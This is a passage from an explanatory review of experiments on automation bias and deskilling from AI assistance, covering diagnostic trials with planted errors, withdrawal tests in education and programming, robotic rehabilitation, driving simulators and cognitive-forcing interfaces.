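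A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light may have made them think harder, but it also gave them a second opinion on the recommendations. A random traffic light would be a useful control because it could make physicians more careful without indicating which recommendations were wrong.

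### Studies that found less harm

Errors that researchers plant may be harder or easier to notice than those a system makes by itself. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4's own errors. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with its advice in one of three formats.

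| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' change in accuracy | Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75 percent | +5.0, could be chance | 25 to 31 percent |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65 percent | +2.5, could be chance | 63 to 80 percent |
| Diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80 percent | +12.2 | 30 percent |

No format reduced average accuracy in the main comparison, although GPT-4 was wrong in at least a fifth of cases. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians catch the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, because radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. Radiologists who saw the reasoning may owe some of their advantage to receiving right answers more often. Each format had only four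 to seven wrong first diagnoses, and these were not all on the same cases.

A doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as an AI system may have followed it or made the mistake independently. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) could distinguish these cases because they randomized whether physicians saw the AI's suggestions. Thirteen family physicians conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, even when the physician couldn't see them.

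When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for physicians who could not see it. About 70 percent of the matches would therefore probably have happened anyway, and seeing the suggestion accounts for about 17 percentage points. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is also compatible with a large effect.

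Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which one of the physician's three diagnoses was correct from 62.3 to 74.6 percent. The cases were deliberately difficult, the unaided physicians could not look anything up, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant. The benefit in an ordinary practice could be smaller.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians answered before and after seeing a model's response. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning didn't help. This result combines worse answers with unchanged ones, which the advice didn't harm, so it can't be read as a rate of harm. The estimate is extremely imprecise, with an odds ratio of 46 and an interval from 6 to 5,868.

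### The break-even error rate

Whether an aid helps on average depends on how often it is wrong, as well as on the gain and the loss. Let g be the points gained when the advice is right, c the points lost when it is wrong, and e the share of cases in which it is wrong. Then

average change = (1 − e)g − ec

This is zero when

e = g / (g + c)

For the aid at the start of this section, g is 10 and c is 30, so the break-even error rate is 10/40, or 25 percent. At an error rate of 5 percent, the aid adds 8 points on average, and at 50 percent it subtracts 10.

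Helping people catch errors raises the break-even rate. If a warning halves the loss from wrong advice to 15 points, the aid helps on average as long as it is wrong in fewer than 40 percent of cases. But a warning that makes people doubt all advice may also halve the gain from right advice to 5 points, which brings the break-even rate back to 25 percent. In trials of warnings, scores should therefore be reported separately for right and wrong advice.

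The gains and losses reported for the nurses give rough break-even rates from 53/(53 + 120), or 31 percent, to 67/(67 + 96), or 41 percent. If every prediction were either as good or as misleading as the extremes in that experiment, the tool would raise average performance as long as fewer than about three in ten predictions were misleading. Many tools would meet that condition, but a hospital could still have good reason to reject one.

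### When errors differ in severity

The formula treats every mistake as equally bad. If the hypothetical aid gives wrong advice in 5 percent of 1,000 cases, it prevents 95 mistakes in the 950 cases where its advice is right and adds 15 in the 50 where it is wrong, so the user makes 80 fewer mistakes overall. But suppose each prevented mistake would have meant an unnecessary visit to a patient's bedside, while each added mistake is a missed emergency that does ten times as much damage. The aid then prevents 95 units of damage but causes 150.

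If an added mistake is s times as serious as a prevented one, the break-even error rate becomes

e = g / (g + sc)

| Severity of an added mistake | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| Same as a prevented one | 25 percent |
| 10 times as serious | 3.2 percent |
| 100 times as serious | 0.3 percent |

An error rate of 1 percent would be excellent in the first row and unacceptable in the last. The ratio can also favor the aid if it prevents serious mistakes and makes only trivial ones. In either case, researchers have to find out which mistakes the aid adds and what their consequences are. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. Patients received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in a tenth of cases.

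### Is following wrong advice over-reliance?

In the experiments where researchers planted errors, the advice was wrong in 25 to 50 percent of cases, which is more than most organizations would tolerate in a working system. The average score from such a trial therefore can't be applied directly to practice. The hypothetical aid would look harmful in a trial where it was wrong in half the cases, but would add 8 points in a clinic where it was wrong 5 percent of the time.

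The loss on each wrong case may carry over better to clinical practice, but it also depends on the error rate. Participants who notice frequent errors become wary, so people who see one error a month might accept it more readily than the trials suggest. But physicians may check more with a real patient than with a written case.

It can also be reasonable to follow an AI system that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the system is right 95 percent of the time, the person is right 80 percent of the time, and she can't tell which cases it gets wrong. She scores 95 percent if she always follows it and 80 percent if she ignores it. An experiment that included only the cases the system gets wrong would show her failing every time, even though always following it is the better policy. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them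 some reason to expect the next one to be correct.

To identify over-reliance, researchers need to know how people do on the same cases without the advice. If people would have been right alone, the advice caused the mistake. The nurses' test and Cusacovich and colleagues' hidden suggestions both allow this comparison.

These experiments also need to show that the person could have known better at the time. One way is to plant errors that she can recognize from information on the screen, or that occur in a type of case where she knows the system is weak. Another is to compare the time a check takes with the time it would save. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, a check finds 80 percent of errors, and each accepted error causes 30 minutes of extra work, checking saves an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × 30 = 1.2 minutes per output. Skipping a one-minute check would then be over-reliance, but skipping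 a two-minute check would not. If each accepted error caused 300 minutes of extra work, any check shorter than 12 minutes would save time on average.

Researchers could randomly assign participants different AI error rates and tell them the rate. People who respond sensibly should check more as the rate rises. If they accept the same wrong answers at 5 percent and at 30 percent, even though checking takes little effort and would catch the errors, trust in a usually correct adviser no longer explains why they accept them.

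## Experiments that take the AI system away

Experiments with planted errors measure how well people perform with a faulty AI system. A withdrawal test takes the system away after a period of use and compares people's performance with that of others who had a different history of use.

The comparison is necessary because a drop in performance after the AI system is removed may mean only that the person has lost a useful tool. A person who takes off her glasses reads worse, but the glasses haven't damaged her eyes. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a study in which Wiles and colleagues gave consultants without technical training an AI system for data science tasks. The consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access, and Wiles and colleagues compared the system to an "exoskeleton". This shows that the consultants depended on the system, but not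 that using it had made them worse at data science.

### Dependence, loss and missed learning

Suppose everyone in a trial scores 70 at the start. Half then practice with an AI system and half practice alone. At the end, the AI group scores 90 with the system and 68 without it, and the control group scores 76.

| Comparison | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 90 − 68 | 22 |
| Fall from baseline | 70 − 68 | 2 |
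| Shortfall against practicing alone | 76 − 68 | 8 |

The dependence of 22 points consists of 14 points of benefit (90 − 76) and 8 points of deskilling. Of those 8 points, only 2 are skill that the AI group had and lost. The other 6 are skill that the control group gained and the AI group didn't. Testing only the AI group, before and after, would show just the 2-point loss, which could easily be mistaken for chance variation.

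Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, build a framework on the comparison between histories. They use the term "human state" for what a person brings to her next task, which can include skill, judgment, motivation, biases and a tendency to rely on AI. The residual effect of a history is

residual effect = state after this history − state after the comparison history

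with both states measured at the same time after the AI use ends. In the example, the residual effect on skill is 68 − 76 = −8. Researchers estimate the effect from the averages of comparable groups.

The comparison history can also include AI. If a third group had used a system that gave only hints and had reached 74, the first group's shortfall would be 6 points instead of 8. A single history can also improve one part of a person's state and worsen another, for example if she learns a skill along with a bias. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues contrast their approach with Anderson and Zaza's proposal to give people paired tasks with and without AI. Paired tasks would measure the 22 points of dependence but not how much of that is deskilling.

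### A mathematics exam after practice with GPT-4

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. GPT Base answered whatever students asked, while GPT Tutor had instructions to withhold direct answers. A control group practiced without AI, and all the students then took an exam without it. The table shows differences from the control group in points out of 100.

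| Version | Practice with AI | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | +13.7 | −5.4 |
| GPT Tutor | +36.1 | −0.4 |

Students with GPT Base did 48 percent better in practice and 17 percent worse on the exam, in relative terms, according to the literature review in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026). *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary of the trial, suggests that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice.

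Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reproduced the figures in the table from the original data but found the exam loss less certain than it had seemed. The trial assigned whole classrooms to each version. Students in the same classroom share a teacher, so 2,848 results from 44 classrooms contain much less independent information than the same number from students assigned individually. The usual correction for this can understate the uncertainty when there are few classrooms and they are unevenly distributed.

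With the usual correction, a loss at least as large as the one with GPT Base would occur about 2 percent of the time if the system had no effect. Two methods designed for small numbers of groups give 10 and 11 percent, and the 95 percent interval then runs from 12.4 points worse to 1.5 points better. The estimate also depends on how the analysis adjusts for differences between teachers, and without that adjustment the loss is only 2.0 points.

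GPT Base may still have been harmful, since most of the values in the interval are losses. But the reanalysis weakens the evidence that GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented harm, because the exam difference between the two versions could also be due to chance.

The result for GPT Tutor is much firmer. It raised practice scores by 36 points but produced no detectable gain on the exam, and the interval rules out a benefit of more than 3.3 points. A school that judged GPT Tutor by practice scores would have greatly overestimated how much students were learning. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Generative AI alone may not be enough*, an experiment with 148 students and an AI tutor for mathematical proofs. Students with the tutor did better on homework, but their exam results did not differ significantly from the control group's.

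Students in the Turkish trial took the exam minutes after practicing, on problems paired with the practice problems, and the 17 percent figure is an average across sessions. The figure therefore doesn't measure forgetting over time, although Park and colleagues used it to estimate a forgetting rate for their skill equations.

### Persistence on problems without AI

People may do worse after losing an AI system because they give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested this in three randomized online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and one group could use GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked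 on the same three test problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on correct answers.

The other two experiments had the same basic design, and the table shows results on the test problems.

| Experiment | Solved after AI | Solved in control group | Skipped after AI | Skipped in control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57 percent | 74 percent | 20 percent | 11 percent |
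| Fractions, with a pretest | 71 percent | 77 percent | 10 percent | 7 percent |
| Reading comprehension | 76 percent | 89 percent | 8 percent | 1 percent |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. The analysis left out people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but members of the AI group could reach three by asking GPT-5. Exclusions, including a few for inattention, removed 43 people from the control group and only 6 from the AI group. If the excluded people would have solved a tenth of the test problems, including them would lower the control group's score to 57 percent and the AI group's to 56 percent.

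Liu and colleagues recognized this problem and used an unaided pretest to decide whom to exclude from the second experiment. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, so both groups lost something before the test. The shortfall shrank from 17 points to 6 but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping was not significant.

In each experiment, extra skipping can explain at most about half of the shortfall, so the AI group must also have given more wrong answers. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. However, these participants faced no penalty for skipping, and people might persist longer in an exam or at work.

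In the second experiment, the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent. But participants chose how to use the system, so those who asked for answers may have been different from the start. The 12 percent who reported not using it solved 89 percent, compared with 77 percent in the control group, although both had worked without AI. The non-users were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the short pretest found no significant differences.

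*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle study that has the same limitation. In a final phase without AI, people who had earlier asked for AI help solved 3.42 items per minute, compared with 3.86 for people who had not. Participants who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask for help, which would produce such a difference even if the help did no harm.

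### Programmers learning a new library

AI can also keep a person from acquiring a new skill. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once, to complete two tasks with it. A randomly chosen half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

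The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI developer where Tamkin works. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance. Some participants spent more than 30 percent of the available time writing questions to the assistant, and this used up much of the time the assistant might have saved.

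Nobody knew Trio at the start, so the 17-point shortfall is entirely due to the AI group learning less. The gap was largest on debugging, or finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they ran into errors and had to resolve them themselves. A programmer who gets working code from an assistant may never see those errors.

The researchers also watched recordings of all the participants and sorted how people used the assistant into six patterns. Average quiz scores ranged from 65 to 86 percent for the three patterns in which people stayed mentally engaged, for instance by asking for explanations, and from 24 to 39 percent for the other three. The groups were very small, since only 26 people had the assistant, and the participants had again chosen their own approach.

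### Better writing after less effort

In Lira, Rogers and colleagues (2025), *Coach not crutch*, people who had practiced with AI did better on a later test without it. The researchers gave 2,238 people a lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as making a text easy to read. Some participants then practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some rewrote it alone, and some did not practice. For the test, everyone rewrote a different letter without AI and with copying and pasting disabled.

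The AI group wrote better letters than people who had practiced alone, by 0.38 standard deviations. The advantage was 0.41 in a second test one day later, which 87 percent of participants took. The AI group had practiced for slightly less time (3.7 minutes compared with 4.2) and had typed about a quarter as much.

These results differ from those on fractions partly because the writers learned so little from practicing alone. A day later, they did no better than people who had not practiced, so the AI group had missed out on very little learning. In the fraction experiments, people who practiced alone saw the correct solution whenever they made a mistake.

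The AI tool, by contrast, gave writers a revised letter that followed the principles of the lesson. In another experiment, people who only read such a letter improved as much as those who practiced with the tool. They seem to have learned from the example. A writer can learn what to aim for from a good letter, but the answer to one fraction problem is little help in solving the next.

Lira and colleagues also compared the tool with better alternatives than practicing alone. In an experiment with 2,997 people, those who had used the tool outperformed those who had used Google Search by 0.46 standard deviations and those who had received personal feedback from professional editors by 0.20. But when other raters chose which applicants to interview, they had no preference between the AI and editor groups. The quality score measured how well a letter followed the five principles the tool was designed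 around, so it may favor people who learned from the tool.

### A bias that remains after the AI system is gone

People can learn an AI system's mistakes. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Vicente and colleagues trained 86 medical students on a diagnostic task that depended on the ratio of dark to light cells. One of two groups had advice from a simulated AI system that was right about most cases but consistently wrong about one difficult type. Both groups then worked without advice.

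| Result without AI | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the type of case the system got wrong | 26 percent | 1 percent |
| Answers matching the system's bias on new, evenly balanced cases | 76 percent | 39 percent |
| Errors on other cases | about 0 percent | about 2 percent |

A single shifted threshold could explain all three results. Suppose a sample is diseased if more than half of its cells are dark, but the system has taught students to call it diseased once 40 percent are dark. They will make mistakes on samples with between 40 and 50 percent dark cells, tend to call evenly balanced samples diseased, and miss fewer of the diseased samples just above 50 percent.

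The participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment also took on an AI system's bias, but they were still seeing its answers between judgments. The students here kept the bias after the advice stopped. The published significance tests overstate the certainty of this result because they treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. A test that reported only average accuracy might have missed the bias if the affected cases were rare.

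In a later experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, students seemed to learn something useful from an AI system. Some of the cases depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion. Of the 289 medical students, 221 trained with AI advice alone, advice with a confidence rating, or advice with feedback on whether the student and the system had been right. The table shows their accuracy in a later phase without AI.

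| Cases | Advice | Advice and confidence | Advice and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30 cases) | 48.0 percent | 46.2 percent | 55.8 percent |
| Known criteria (40 cases) | 78.3 percent | 80.1 percent | 74.2 percent |
| All 70 cases | 65.3 percent | 65.5 percent | 66.3 percent |

Cabitza and Vicente take the higher score in the top row as a sign that students had learned the hidden criterion. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the right answer to all 30 hidden-criterion cases was "positive", so a student who answered "positive" every time would score 100 percent on them without having learned anything.

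Every diagnosis requires a threshold for how much evidence is enough to say yes. If feedback made students lower that threshold, they would get more of the hidden-criterion cases right and make more mistakes on cases where the answer was no. The results fit this explanation. Compared with students who had only advice, the feedback group got about 2.3 more of the 30 hidden-criterion cases right but 1.6 fewer of the other 40.

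They are also compatible with real learning, or with a mixture of the two. To tell which, researchers would need similar-looking cases in which the hidden criterion is absent and the right answer is no. Students who had learned the criterion would say yes only when it was present, while students with a lower threshold would say yes to both kinds of case. The experiment also assigned students by birth month instead of at random, which is probably harmless but assumes that birth month doesn't affect the results.

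### How long the differences last

Most withdrawal tests happen very soon after people stop using AI. The table puts several of the results on a common scale. The figures for Bastani and colleagues come from the survey in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Negative numbers mean people did worse after using AI than after practicing without it.

| Trial | Time of the test | Difference in standard deviations |
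|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Minutes later | −0.19 |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Minutes later | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with a pretest | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Shen and Tamkin | Same session | −0.74 |
| Lira and colleagues | Same session | +0.38 |
| Lira and colleagues | Next day | +0.41 |

If people are tested immediately after they lose an AI system, a temporary adjustment may look like a loss of skill. In the steering model, a person who has grown used to a helper corrects too gently when it disappears, but recovers as soon as she raises her gain. Someone who has been working with an AI system might likewise need a few problems to readjust to working alone. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effects they found last for hours or days. They cite a trial by Barcaui in which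 undergraduates still performed worse some time after doing coursework with AI.

Longer studies are less common. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month study of chess clubs in which students who could ask an AI tutor for help at any time improved by 30 percent, while students who received only controlled, automatic help improved by 64 percent. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the students with help on demand also practiced less. Because both groups had AI, the study compares two ways of providing it and doesn't show whether either group would have done better without it.

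One difficulty with a delayed test is that the comparison group keeps changing too. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues show this with an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on 375 people who held a strong misconception about psychology. One group discussed the misconception with an AI system, another read a textbook passage that addressed it, and a third discussed a neutral topic with an AI system. Participants rated their belief in the misconception from 0 to 100.

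Immediately afterward, belief was 36.6 points lower in the group that had discussed the misconception than in the neutral group. Two months later, the difference was 20.8 points. Of that 15.8-point decrease, 6.0 points came from belief rising in the discussion group and 9.8 from belief falling in the neutral group, which had received no correction. The researchers had picked each person's strongest misconception, and unusually high ratings tend to be lower when people give them again, which may explain part of the neutral group's fall. The AI discussion's advantage over the textbook group was 9.8 points at first and 8.2 after two months, with no detectable change.

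The same could happen with skills. If the 8-point shortfall in the invented trial shrank to 4 points after a month, the AI group might have improved from 68 to 72, or the control group might have forgotten some of what it had learned and fallen from 76 to 72. Only the first would be a recovery, so researchers who run a delayed test have to report each group's scores as well as the difference between them.

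### Is unaided performance the right yardstick?

Some researchers object that these tests measure the wrong thing. People often use notes, calculators and other aids to reduce mental work, which psychologists call cognitive offloading. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that an external resource can, under some conditions, be part of a person's thinking. On this view, a writer who always has a language model should be judged with it, just as an accountant is judged with a spreadsheet. In the invented trial, the AI group's work would then count as 14 points better than the control group's, and its 8-point shortfall would be irrelevant.

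The fact that the system won't always be available is a weak reply if the concern is average performance. If the system is down 1 percent of the time, an 8-point shortfall lowers the average by 0.08 points. Outages matter more when they are long or when they happen at times when mistakes are especially serious. Bainbridge's operators face the second problem, because they have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

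A stronger reason to care about unaided skill is that people need it to catch an AI system's errors, even when the system is available. Suppose the system makes mistakes in 50 of 1,000 pieces of code. A programmer who catches 70 percent of them misses 15, while one who catches 50 percent misses 25. Shen and Tamkin chose their quiz questions with error detection in mind, and they warn that more capable AI systems will be harder to supervise if people understand less of the code.

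A second AI system might find the mistakes better than a person could, which would make the programmer's own skill matter less. A quiz score is also only an indirect measure of how well someone supervises. A more direct test would give people with different histories of AI use some faulty AI-generated code, let them use their normal tools, and count the faults they find. This would measure the skill under the conditions where they need it, and defenders of offloading could hardly object that the test takes away the tool.

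Some skills also matter because others build on them. Liu and colleagues argue that although a calculator can do fractions, a student who hasn't mastered them can't go on to algebra. This argument applies mainly to people who are still learning, since an engineer who has done algebra for years loses less by letting a program handle the fractions.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues propose that people aim for "governable dependence" rather than as much independence as possible. This is dependence that is visible, suits the person's role and preserves the abilities the role still requires. The hard part is deciding which abilities those are. Shen and Tamkin had to decide this for programmers when they wrote their quiz. They tested whether people could read code, debug it and understand its concepts, but left out questions on writing it, partly because an AI system or a web search can easily correct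 syntax mistakes.

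## Experiments with assistance that keeps the person practising

If a job still requires a skill, the assistance has to leave the person enough of the work to maintain that skill. Rehabilitation engineers have faced this problem for decades with robots that move a stroke patient's arm or leg. Recovery depends on the patient's own effort, but patients tend to leave the work to the robot. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* calls this slacking, an automatic, slow reduction in effort when the movement error is small.

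### Why effort falls when a robot removes the error

Emken, Benitez and Reinkensmeyer (2007), in *Human-robot cooperative movement training*, describe the person and the robot with equations of the same form. In simplified form, each one's effort in the next movement is

next effort = f × last effort + g × error

Here f is the fraction of their effort that the person and the machine each keep from one movement to the next, and g is the gain, the fraction of the error that each adds to their effort as a correction. Suppose a movement needs 100 units of force, and the error is the part that neither supplies. The person has an f of 0.9 and a g of 0.5. Alone, she drops a tenth of her effort after each movement and adds half the error. Her effort settles when these amounts are equal, which makes it five times the error, so she supplies about 83 units and the error is about 17.

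A robot with the same gain now helps her. If its f is 1, it never reduces its force and adds more whenever there is an error. The error shrinks toward zero, so nothing prompts her to restore the effort she drops, and the robot ends up carrying the whole load. If its f is 0.8, its force settles at 2.5 times the error. She then supplies 59 units and the robot 29, leaving an error of 12.

| Robot's f | Person's effort | Robot's effort | Error | Error if the robot is switched off |
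|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 71 | 14 | 14 | 29 |
| 0.8 | 59 | 29 | 12 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 45 | 45 | 9 | 55 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Twenty movements after the robot with an f of 1 joins in, the error has fallen from 17 to 3.5, which looks like progress, but the robot is taking over and the person's effort has fallen from 83 to 33. Switching the robot off at that point would make the error jump to 67. Her effort would return to 80 within three movements, because this model includes no loss of ability. The lost effort matters more for a patient, because her recovery depends on it.

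Slacking can also be a sensible way to save effort. According to *Computational neurorehabilitation*, people adapting to a new force behave as if they were minimizing a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort. If error has five times the weight of effort, the person's best choice is to supply five sixths of the force the robot leaves to her, which gives exactly the efforts in the table.

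Emken and colleagues conclude that the robot must be designed to reduce its help faster than the person reduces her effort, so its f must be lower than hers. This makes the error larger, 12 units instead of none in the example, but still smaller than it would be if she worked alone. In the simplified model, the person's share shrinks gradually as the robot's f rises, with no sudden change when the two fractions are equal.

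### Fading help on a treadmill

Emken and colleagues tested the rule on ten healthy people walking on a treadmill. To simulate an impairment, a robot attached to the lower leg pushed it upward during each forward swing, with a peak force of about 6 percent of body weight. People stepped too high at first and then learned to push back. To see how much of the push a person had learned to counteract, the researchers sometimes turned it off for a single step without warning. Someone who had learned to push back would then step too low, an error called an after-effect.

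The same robot could also help by canceling part of its own push. In the first version, the help kept errors small from the start but never faded completely, because the robot kept responding to ordinary variation in people's steps as well as to larger errors. The second version ignored errors smaller than about three standard deviations of a person's normal step height, or roughly 4 cm. The help then faded to zero for all ten people and returned briefly when a step's error exceeded that limit. After-effects were not detectably different from those after unaided practice, so people seem to have learned to counteract the whole push.

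For the third version, the researchers set the robot's f to 0.90, above the average of 0.76 they had measured in earlier walkers. With the four people who tried it, the robot ended up canceling 62, 88, 99 and 117 percent of the push, and the after-effects were significantly smaller than after unaided practice. This supports the prediction that a robot that reduces its help too slowly takes over from the person. It doesn't show that the limit lies at the person's own f, because the settings in the first two versions were equivalent to an f of about 0.40 and nobody tested values between that and 0.90.

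Each assisted phase lasted only 200 steps, while rehabilitation takes months. Emken and colleagues also warn that their method may slow learning, because people experience the full push only gradually. In earlier work, two of them found that briefly making errors larger sped up learning. Gradually reducing help therefore makes most sense when large errors are dangerous or discouraging.

*Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* describes a study in which stroke patients slacked, letting an adaptive robot do most of the work of lifting their arm. When the engineers made the robot reduce its force whenever the error was small, the patients worked harder, and the tracking error rose only slightly. *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke* mentions two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the comparison therapy.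 One trial used an early walking robot that did not actively address slacking, and the other used a robot that moved patients' wrists while they remained passive. Slacking could explain both results, but so could other differences between the therapies.

### Choosing where a driver needs practice

Walking repeats the same movement, so a robot can fade its help over time. A driver may need practice on one bend and none on the next. Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, present a method that adjusts help to the situation. It works in three steps:

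1. **Estimate where the driver can improve.** For each combination of position and speed, the program predicts how well a learner would do from there with help and without it. The difference, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is the situation's "learnability". It is low where the driver would succeed anyway and where she would fail even with help.
2. **Steer toward those situations.** The program scores several possible paths, giving equal weight to learnability and to performance on the task. A path with a performance of 0.9 and a learnability of 0.2 scores 0.55, so it loses to one with 0.7 and 0.6, which scores 0.65.
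3. **Help less there.** The machine's share of control is its normal share times (1 − learnability). If the normal share is 0.8, it drops to 0.2 where learnability is 0.75.

The learnability estimate subtracts unaided from assisted performance, so it measures dependence in one situation. It is highest where help improves performance most, but practice may be more useful elsewhere. For example, a machine with 80 percent of the control might get a beginner through a bend that is far too hard for her to learn from.

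Srivastava and colleagues ran two driving-simulator studies, each with three groups of ten people. One group practiced with Proximal State Nudging, one practiced alone, and one practiced with ordinary blended control, in which the car always combined the driver's inputs with a machine's. Everyone drove unaided before and after practice. The table compares the nudging group with the other two.

| Outcome | Compared with blended control | Compared with practicing alone |
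|---|---|---|
| Racing: gain in unaided lap time | About 5 times as large | Significantly smaller |
| Racing: gain in smoothness and similarity to an expert | Larger | Significantly larger |
| Racing: collisions during practice | Low in both groups | Less than half as many |
| Parking: unaided gain from the practiced angle | Larger, but mostly not statistically clear | Larger, but mostly not statistically clear |
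| Parking: unaided gain from a new angle | More than 7 times as large | Larger |
| Parking: collisions during practice | Significantly more | Less than 60 percent as many |

In racing, participants were told to finish the lap as quickly as possible, and those who practiced alone improved their lap times most. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these drivers concentrated on lap time and neglected other aspects of good driving. Practicing alone was still the best choice for someone who cared only about lap time in the simulator, but on a real track avoiding collisions would matter more.

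The large ratios need some caution because a gain of 0.7 seconds is seven times a gain of 0.1, and a small average gain is hard to measure with ten people per group. The program also used fixed learnability estimates from other novices, so the studies did not test whether it can track an individual's progress. The paper presents the method as a remedy for skill atrophy, but the studies measured how much learners improved in a session of about an hour, so they can't show whether an experienced driver would keep her skill.

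### Making people think before they see the answer

A designer can control when a person sees a recommendation, even though it has no physical force to reduce gradually. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three interfaces that do this. In the first, people had to give their own answer before they saw the advice, and could then revise their answer. In the second, the advice appeared only if they clicked a button. In the third, they had to wait 30 seconds for it. Medical researchers call measures like these cognitive forcing, because they interrupt quick, habitual decisions.

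The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals. They had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a substitute with a similar flavor. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The comparison interfaces showed its advice and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed a confidence level when the system was unsure.

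| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all questions | 42 percent | 56 percent | 57 percent |
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49 percent | 8 percent | 27 percent |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | not applicable | 64 percent | 48 percent |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

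Cognitive forcing recovered less than half of the performance people lost when the AI's advice was wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no evidence that answering before seeing the advice works better than clicking a button to see it or waiting for it to appear.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people do slightly worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages, they found the ingredient about 67 percent of the time in those cases, compared with 72 percent when the advice appeared immediately. If forcing lowers accuracy by 5 points when the AI is right and raises it by 19 when the AI is wrong, it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about 21 percent of the time. With an error rate of 5 percent, it would lower overall accuracy by about 4 points. These figures are rough, and the 5-point drop could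 be due to chance, but an interface that suits a mediocre system may not suit a good one.

People found the forcing designs significantly more complex. They were also slightly less keen to use them, though that difference could be due to chance. People who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user ratings could end up with more over-reliance.

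The delay adds 6.5 minutes to a block of 13 questions. Buçinca and colleagues did not measure decision time, so the time added by the other two designs is unknown. They also gave no later test without AI. Answering first makes people practise, but the experiment can't show that they keep or gain any skill from it.

The benefit may depend on the user's need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers, including the substitute, from 2 to 11 percent among people who scored high on this measure. Among those who scored low, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be due to chance. Both groups got much better at finding the ingredient itself.

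### A program that decides when to help

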